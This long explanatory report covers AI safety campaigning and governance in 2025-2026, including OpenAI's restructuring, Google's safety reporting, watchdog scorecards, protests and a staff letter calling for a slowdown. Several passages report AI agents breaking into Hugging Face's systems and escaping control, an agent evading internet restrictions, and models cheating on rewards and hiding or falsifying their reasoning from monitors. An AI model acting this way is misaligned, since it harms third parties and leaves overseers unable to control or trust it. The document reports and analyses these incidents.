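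Discovery can give bereaved parents access to a closed company's records, but here it let OpenAI seek its critics' files. A large company can pay for its response to a subpoena from its legal budget, while a group of three people has to find a lawyer and stop other work. Former employees may also be less willing to talk to the group if their messages could end up with OpenAI. Johnston said the Midas Project was afterwards unable to get liability insurance. OpenAI sought these records only after it had conceded control, so the subpoenas did not affect that decision, but they made the next campaign harder to run.

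### Who caused the reversal

Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, said the board had decided in May after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general. The influence of the attorneys general is the more believable part of his explanation, because a company would rather say it had listened to the public than that it had yielded to a regulator. Jennings's office said the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

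The attorneys general acted partly on their own initiative. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the plan, three months before EyesOnOpenAI's first letter. But Public Citizen had been urging Bonta to investigate since January 2024, and both officials would have found it harder to approve the original plan after former employees and Nobel laureates had argued against it. The campaigners' influence is easier to see in the terms, where the power to remove directors and the duty to put the mission first, at least on safety, both resemble what they had asked for in May.

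In February 2025 Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, which made it harder for OpenAI to put a low price on them. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend him off. That was two months before the petition and the open letter, so OpenAI may have had its own reasons to want something like the Class N shares. In March a federal judge refused Musk's request to block the conversion but offered an early trial, which left investors uncertain.

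Investors had pushed for the conversion but lost little by the reversal, because they had never controlled the nonprofit's board and still got rid of the profit caps. Two months after the settlement, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. The public had the most money at stake in the caps, and OpenAI would probably have resisted much harder if the attorneys general had insisted on keeping them.

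## Protests and scorecards over published safety promises

Most of the safety promises AI developers have made are voluntary, so courts cannot enforce them as they can OpenAI's settlement with California. Campaigners can still check whether a company has kept its promises and publicise what they find. They did this most thoroughly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in March 2025 without the safety report that Google had led governments to expect. Google has since tested and reported earlier, but the leading developers have weakened some of their other promises.

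### Gemini 2.5 Pro

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in France, according to ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* quotes two further pledges, which apply to each new model. A company would assess the model's risks before deploying it, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate", and would explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments took part.

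A company could keep the second pledge without letting any government test its models, as long as it disclosed that none had. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that companies could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial details. Disclosing whether a government had tested a model would be unlikely to do either.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with no safety report. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card at the full launch. But by then Google had offered the model to all its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions. Google told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release, but would not say whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government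 body that tests advanced models, had taken part.

The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It had only a brief section on safety, and its length was six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's. A 17-page version followed on 28 April. It described specific tests and reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. It also mentioned outside testers without naming them.

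On 30 June PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. It had announced more than 100 participants, and PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) called the event its biggest yet. Its volunteers also emailed their members of Parliament and asked them to sign a letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August, lists 63 signatories, including peers, bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Press reports put the number at 60. The signatories asked Google to:

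1. treat any publicly accessible model as deployed;
2. set a timeline for publishing safety reports on all future models;
3. state for each model which governments and independent groups tested it, and when.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the institute had tested Gemini 2.5. When TIME pressed for details, Google conceded that it had given the institute the model only after the release. It also named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

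Google can defend itself on the first pledge by pointing to the words "as appropriate", and PauseAI accuses it only of breaking the pledge's spirit. Its breach of the second pledge is much clearer. For five months Google would not say publicly whether a government had tested the model, and it answered only when a reporter asked about a letter signed by dozens of politicians.

Other developers had lapsed too. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model. By late August, xAI had published nothing on the safety of Grok 4, released in July. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby.

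### What Google did with later models

A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. It also published a separate report on the model's dangerous capabilities. PauseAI UK claims part of the credit for the early access.

The claim is plausible because Google's admission to TIME had been embarrassing and no law required it to show the institute anything. But Google may have already planned the change, and nobody outside the company has seen how it decided.

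The evidence that the letter led to the fuller reporting is weaker. Google had said in April that a model card would accompany the full launch, and Newsom signed California's SB 53 a month after the letter. Since January 2026, that law has required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, before or when they deploy a new model. The law meets most of the signatories' second demand and part of their third. If a company again called a public release "experimental", it might have to justify that label to California's attorney general.

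### How outsiders keep score

PauseAI examined one release. Other groups compare companies with each other, and their methods differ in how much judgement they involve.

The simplest scorecards check whether a company did what it had promised. The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog that later helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, tracked all sixteen Seoul signatories and reported in February 2025 that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the pledge on safety frameworks. This kind of scoring is hard to dispute, but a company can pass by publishing a weak framework on time.

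The nonprofit SaferAI scores companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score comes with a quotation and a reason, so a company can challenge it. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which suggests that much of the shortfall is not due to a lack of known methods.

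Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" when describing drastic steps like pausing development. SB 53 may encourage this loose wording because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework.

The third scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), covers conduct as well as documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, press reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

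### How Google DeepMind got a C

For each domain, every expert decides how much each indicator matters and gives a letter grade. The institute averages these grades, and the six domains count equally towards the overall grade.

| Domain | Grade | Points | What reviewers credited | What they criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 | Documented tests for dangerous capabilities | No formal audit; Google pays outside testers |
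| Current harms | C | 2.0 | Strong watermarking of AI output | Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm |
| Safety frameworks | C | 2.0 | Sound security levels | Unclear who can stop a launch; a weakened pause pledge |
| Existential safety | D | 1.0 | Research, and support for outside researchers | No explicit strategy for controlling far more capable systems |
| Governance and accountability | C- | 1.7 | Some channels for raising concerns | Complaints of retaliation against staff |
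| Information sharing | B- | 2.7 | More disclosure than most rivals | Lobbying at odds with Hassabis's public statements |

The points add up to 11.7, for an average of 1.95 across the six domains. The published score is 2.01 because the institute averages the exact domain scores, and each letter grade's point value seems to be the lowest score in its band. That would also explain why OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, since a C+ starts at 2.3.

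The choice of domains made little difference to DeepMind's grade. Leaving out existential safety, which some readers may think too speculative to grade, would raise its score to about 2.2, still a C.

The evidence for one indicator included Google's tests of whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could help with cyberattacks, among them 50 challenges built with an outside firm. The model reached Google's alert threshold but not the higher level that Google's framework treats as critical. Reviewers could judge whether the tests were well designed and properly described, but they could not rerun them, and Google had set both thresholds.

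### What the grades miss

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also leaves out some important practices, such as spending on protecting model weights from theft, because companies seldom disclose them.

The 2026 edition ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, largely because of its broad testing and its use of outside evaluators. The evidence stopped at 3 June, weeks before the Hugging Face attack and months before Bonta's lawsuit alleged that OpenAI's agents had repeatedly escaped its control, so the reviewers had no way of counting the alleged escapes. They did notice a related weakness, that OpenAI had completed outside testing only after a period of broad internal use, and recommended that it assess the risks of internal use beforehand.

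The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on catastrophic risk, and several members of its grading panel share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before. Two of the 37 indicators measure whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A developer that openly aims to build superintelligence is bound to do badly on the second.

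Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers add the safety controls themselves. This is fair for some safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral has no safety framework. The Chinese companies have a better defence, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) conceded that it was marking them on self-governance and public disclosure, which matter less in a country that regulates advanced AI.

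Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, which he said had at first shown little interest in answering it. But xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, ignored this one. Two companies had published their whistleblowing policies by July 2026, up from one a year earlier, but this may not be due to the survey, because a separate campaign had asked companies to publish them.

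The grades have hardly changed. In the December edition, few marks were above a C and every company got a D or an F for existential safety (Kulp, 2025). In July, Google DeepMind's overall grade was unchanged and OpenAI's had slipped. The scorecards also did not prevent companies from retreating on their promises. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

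### Hunger strikes and marches

Some campaigners concluded that companies would respond only to protests that were harder to ignore. In September 2025 a few activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligent AI. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, spent a week of his hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office. He told Transformer, for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that the way to pressure a company was "by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

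The marches of 2026 were larger than earlier ones but still small. In February about 300 people, by the organisers' count, walked past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in King's Cross, London. The organisers called it the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. In March Trazzi's Stop the AI Race rallied outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put attendance there at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

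PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. It bases this on a handful of events, and doubling is easier when attendance is low. Even at that rate, growing from 300 people to the million-person march the group hopes for would take almost seven years, and many of its members expect dangerous AI much sooner.

The marchers in San Francisco wanted chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else did. All three leading developers have said something close to this. Hassabis did so before the march, at the World Economic Forum, and OpenAI and Anthropic followed in June, shortly before employees called for a slowdown in a July letter. Nothing connects these statements to the protests. They also committed the companies to little, since the Future of Life Institute found that no company would have to move first and that none had defined what would trigger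 a pause.

### Whether protest changes minds

Most of the evidence on the effects of protest comes from other causes. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, examined Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactics, and Insulate Britain itself declared that they had failed. But Social Change Lab credits the protests with making insulation a prominent issue, which helped more moderate groups win changes in policy. British energy bills also rose steeply soon afterwards, so some of those changes might have come anyway.

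Researchers call the influence of a movement's radical wing on the rest of the movement a radical flank effect, and it can help or hurt. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that violence in particular can make a whole movement feel "tarnished". In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist, reportedly a senior member of the group Stop AI, allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

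In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally, but many social media users with no connection to the movement cheered.

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, fears that visible protest will lead people to associate serious safety organisations with cranks. Transformer's writer drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the attack, arguing that a broad movement would give angry people something better to do. The climate movement gives her view some support, since decades of alarming messages have led to little violence against oil executives.

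### Extinction or present harms

Campaigners disagree about what a broader movement should talk about. In March 2026 Social Change Lab published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. Local disputes fit this pattern. A petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures, six times the number of people at the London march, and the project did not go ahead.

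John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction from AI, wants the movement to take "side roads" through children's safety, jobs and data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI, and that the organised groups that turn up will decide what the law contains.

Leicht objects that those groups will want other things. A law that limits data centres' water use or children's time with chatbots does nothing about a model that could help someone make a weapon. He would rather rely on experts' credibility and the public's existing, if vague, support for regulation.

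The trial measured willingness to act, not what people would demand once they had joined, so it cannot settle this argument. Other research weakens the fear that the two messages compete. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. One concern can also lead to the other, as in the states' suits against OpenAI. The London march tested this in practice. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms, and the two groups had equal numbers of marchers.

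The conditions for a larger movement have also improved. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, written by a Social Change Lab researcher in 2025, lists five conditions: grievances, trigger events, leaders, resources and political opportunities. AI had not yet had its trigger event then. The Hugging Face attack and a wave of lawsuits over deaths have followed, though the movement still lacks a leader most of the public would recognise.

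### Anthropic's draft bill

In autumn 2026 critics forced Anthropic into a partial retreat without street protests. The company had been privately circulating a draft federal law on AI, and the text leaked. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, set out the objections.

Under the draft, the federal government could stop a developer from training a model only if the commerce secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one federal court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would give no weight to the regulator's opinion, and an order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin doubted that even a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction within a year would clearly qualify.

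The draft would also have barred states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and test results, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents. That would have overridden most of SB 53, including the rule that now requires Google to report on a model at release. Another clause appeared to remove states' power to halt a dangerous model, but a drafting error left it without effect.

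After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had reason to want a power to stop developers that officials could not easily use, and a strict judge would protect it from a politically motivated order. Wiblin accepted this but argued that it was a reason to leave the power with the states. Failing that, he suggested letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court. This second proposal would keep the judge's protection and would still work if a commerce secretary were too friendly to the industry to act. A developer could object that it might then face cases from fifty states.

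After heavy criticism online, Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem to communication. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the section on state law so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether models have kill switches. It did not agree to let states halt training or deployment themselves, an issue Wiblin considers the most important in AI regulation.

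Anthropic made the concession quickly, in response to a specific complaint, and almost certainly would not have done so if the draft had stayed private. Wiblin thinks companies give way in such cases partly because they fear their own staff will come to see them as the villains, and he urged Anthropic's employees to keep objecting. The company has so far promised only to change a proposal, and Congress could pass something quite different.

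## The 2026 staff call to slow AI development

By the time Wiblin advised Anthropic's staff to keep objecting, late in 2026, employees of most leading American developers had already made their worries public. In July more than 1,100 of them signed a letter asking the US government to help prepare ways to slow AI development. By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work that year, but they acted separately and gave safety or security as the reason, not the letter. At the start of December the industry still had no binding agreement to slow down.

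### The letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face and at least one other company. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the companies were building AI too quickly, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times.

A week after the disclosure, staff of the competing companies published a joint letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). The attack probably attracted signatures but is unlikely to have prompted the letter. The text does not mention the attack, and organisers would have struggled to collect so many names from rival companies in seven days.

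The signatories worried that automating AI research could make progress outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to this. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and there is no way to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a collective slowdown.

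The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised this as the letter's cleverest feature, because people could sign it while disagreeing about whether it was time to act. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows how much they disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the letter's website that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive.

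The request was also easy for executives to support, since it required nothing of their companies. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic had made supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The year before, OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode, one of the two nonprofits that helped organise the letter.

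So the letter was only partly a protest. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, told Fortune (2026) that agreement among so many staff of different companies was "striking". He was right, but it is hard to separate what the staff wanted from what their employers were already willing to say. On 4 June, nearly eight weeks earlier, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

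### How many staff signed

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user, saved that evening. Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267) withheld their names. Simon Willison, a software developer, recorded 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

One signatory guessed that 8 to 10 percent of frontier AI staff had signed. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reprinted, checked the proportion on the evening of 28 July by comparing the list of signatories with each company's employee count on LinkedIn.

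| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

The guess of 8 percent is right for Anthropic but about double the actual share for the three companies together. Reaching 8 percent across all three would have taken about 2,100 signatures.

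LinkedIn headcounts are rough. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* gives 5,300 employees at the end of September, citing Anthropic's own filing. Anthropic was growing fast, so it probably had fewer in July, which would put the true share of its staff who signed above 10 percent. The estimated share for Google is probably too high, because some signatories worked in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business.

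The signatory may have meant only technical staff, although recruiters and sales staff signed too. The 1,095 signatures would be 8 to 10 percent of a workforce of about 11,000 to 13,700, which is roughly half the LinkedIn total.

Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than other employees, as thezvi pointed out. Losing them would hurt a developer most, so the letter carried more weight than one would expect from 4 percent. Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the only one conspicuously missing, according to thezvi.

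### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published an outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. It found that about 700 agents took part. Legislators and staff no longer had to rely only on OpenAI's account of the attack. On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of state laws on frontier AI called that summer's incidents a "warning shot".

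On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter, resigned publicly. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". He told the New York Times that his worries had grown gradually, with incidents such as the Hugging Face attack adding to them, until "it kind of snapped".

Coxon revealed no secret document. His colleagues recognised the argument at once, and one wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". This is close to what Alexander means by societalization, since a worry that staff had mostly discussed among themselves became a public matter. Coxon's exit also made it easier for others to speak out. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, wrote the same day that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Two days later Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the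 Coalition of Concerned AI Staff and urged researchers to consider how they could use their leverage by staying.

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, but that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. Anthropic committed to only one of his proposals without waiting for other companies. It would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Altman and Musk quickly agreed with the essay, and Hassabis also supported it. Altman had told his staff that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

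Coxon may have affected when the essay appeared but probably didn't change Amodei's views, because Amodei had signed the July letter and his company had taken a similar position in June. But the endorsements came in a week when employees at several companies were urging their executives to pause, and a chief executive who rejected the essay would have had to explain himself to them.

More resignations followed in October, including that of David Robinson, who had overseen the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches. He was not mainly worried about extinction, according to thezvi. Robinson wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted AI companies to use the expertise of such industries, and to develop new science before they built much more capable systems.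 Any company could meet the first demand on its own by hiring people with that expertise. That week OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers.

### What the companies stopped

It is easy to agree with an essay, so what the companies stopped doing is better evidence. Most of the entries below come from their own announcements, and the Wall Street Journal first reported the shelved release. Anthropic mentioned the last entry to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data.

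| Made public | Company | What it stopped or delayed | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Safety after the Hugging Face attack |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Safety after the Hugging Face attack |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and riskier training tasks | Several weeks | Better alignment and security |
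| 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards | An agent in training had evaded internet restrictions |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not stated | The model fell short of OpenAI's safety standards |
| 24 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of a recent model | Not stated | More time for security |

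No company named its staff or outside campaigners as the reason. It is easy to believe that they did not cause OpenAI's first pause. By 30 July, two days after the letter came out and well before Coxon resigned, Altman was saying that the attack had forced the company to pause training. An accident of that kind would have alarmed managers even without the letter.

The later decisions are harder to attribute. When OpenAI halted work in September, its researchers had been asking for a pause for weeks, and the company would rather say that its safety system had worked than that it had given in to them. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI returned to the subject on 18 November, again attributing the delays to its own standards. It also described a new system, Control Room, that lets it monitor and stop the computing jobs its models run. Staff pressure may have led managers to set stricter standards,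 but nobody outside the company has seen enough to tell.

The evidence of staff influence on political spending is stronger. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) summarises an Axios report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dropped plans to spend another $25 million. Axios took this as a sign of researchers' power over their companies' political strategy. Developers were paying the most sought-after researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so one resignation could cost a company more than Brockman had meant to spend.

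The pauses also did not amount to an industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between two of the pauses. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, less than three weeks after Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay. In November a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. He had produced the proof with an unreleased version of Claude.

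### Why the companies did not slow down together

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be safer if they all slowed down, but a company that slowed alone would lose customers, staff and investors to the others, so each has a reason to carry on whatever the rest do. A few firms that deal with each other repeatedly can solve a problem like this, because each can punish cheating later, but only if they notice it. Rivals can see a product launch but not a training run or a model used only internally, so a promise to slow down means little unless somebody can check it. The best argument for embedded evaluators is that they could do this checking.

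**Antitrust law.** According to the New York Times, the companies feared legal trouble if they agreed to pause together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit output. A good motive is not a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the law does not allow the argument that competition itself is dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back work on pollution controls. That agreement harmed the public, whereas a pause in AI might protect people, but both would be agreements between rivals to develop something more slowly.

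However, competitors may lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition, as the Supreme Court held in 1961 and confirmed in the Pennington case of 1965. The companies' leaders could therefore sign a letter to Washington more safely than a contract with each other. The government could also remove much of the risk, because the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and the Defense Production Act gives a defence to some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. Antitrust law is therefore a poor reason for the companies to give up on a public pact, though it is a good reason to avoid a private one.

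Both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies must file before a listing, is dated 26 October, and the company was trading on Nasdaq by late November. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators but not to slowing down on its own. In his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, the process that the July letter wanted governments to be able to slow, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

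Anthropic has also promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. About half is due by 2030. Anthropic could use much of that computing capacity to serve customers with existing models during a pause, but the bills would be harder to pay if those models fell behind.

Shareholders are a weaker constraint on Anthropic than they may seem. Its seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and four of them can decide how to vote it. If the founders wanted to slow down, outside investors could sell their shares but could not easily stop them. Staff have their own money at stake, since the company's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion at the end of June. Employees who call for a slowdown are arguing against their financial interest, which makes them more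 believable.

American companies and officials fear that a pause would let Chinese companies overtake them, and Chinese start-ups already have competitive models. The July signatories answered that the effort should be international. Another possible reply is that some trailing developers depend on the leading ones. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, probably including other developers that train their models on Claude's answers. If leading models improved more slowly, those developers would have less to copy. But they would still catch up, and nobody knows how much of their progress comes from copying.

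Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attacked the letter on the day it appeared, although his chief scientist had signed it. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) also describes a rival letter, backed by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, in favour of open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. Companies cannot recall these models after release, so a limit on frontier AI becomes harder to enforce as open-weight models become more capable. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it sells the chips developers use to train their models.

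### The White House Accord and the election

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its terms do not limit how fast a company may develop its models, so Meta and Nvidia could sign without changing their position. The Associated Press reported that Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

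An auditor could still be useful if it published what it found. But the July letter asked for an international way to slow the whole industry, which the accord did not provide. A signatory could also drop its promises as easily as Google dropped its weapons pledge.

Congress passed nothing binding either. One senator had already blocked Kennedy's bill on emergency off switches, and Grassley's whistleblower bill also failed to pass by unanimous consent. The most serious talks were between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, on the day of the accord, that these talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that his committee could not take up a bill until after the election.

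In the election on 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. AI had become an important election issue within a few months of the Hugging Face attack, but the poll does not show that voters wanted development to slow down. The question combined AI and data centres, so voters angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as those afraid of extinction. The poll also does not show which party these voters chose or whether the issue changed their vote.

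The result will matter more through who holds office, because a new attorney general can drop or expand a predecessor's case. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in five more states, including Iowa, one of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October.

### The November warnings

On 24 November Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be solved. Others wanted the companies to keep such models for internal use, or to stop training new ones.

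The sources described two problems. The first is that developers rely on reinforcement learning for much of their recent progress, but more capable models are better at earning rewards by cheating, including by getting round safety restrictions. The second is that developers have monitored models partly by reading the reasoning they write before answering, but the most advanced models now show less of it. Sources told Mills that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the people checking it. If so, the companies are losing one of their main ways to detect this cheating.

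Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is right, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI. It also counts against the compromise that some staff favoured, but leaves open whether to train the models at all. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) treated the report as another round of scaremongering. The companies do benefit when people think their products are extraordinarily powerful, and Mills's sources were anonymous. But the staff's claim that a product could not safely go on sale was bad news for Anthropic's new shareholders. Its shares fell below their offer price for the first time that morning, though nothing shows that the report caused the fall. Nobody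 outside the companies can examine the models, so neither the staff nor the sceptics can prove their case.

Two days before the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed "common limits" for the whole industry in an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would pass a limit only once they understood their models' behaviour well enough. He also published figures on OpenAI's pre-training progress, the kind of data that competing companies normally want to keep secret. This went further than Amodei's essay by letting other companies compare the figures with their own and work out where a limit might lie. Altman wrote that he hoped the field could agree on common limits, but no company had announced that it accepted any.

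Democrats in Congress reacted quickly to the November report. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called waiting until the next year "absolutely indefensible," according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Congress was still likely to wait, because Democrats would not control either house until January and many members were busy with a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and chip sales to China.

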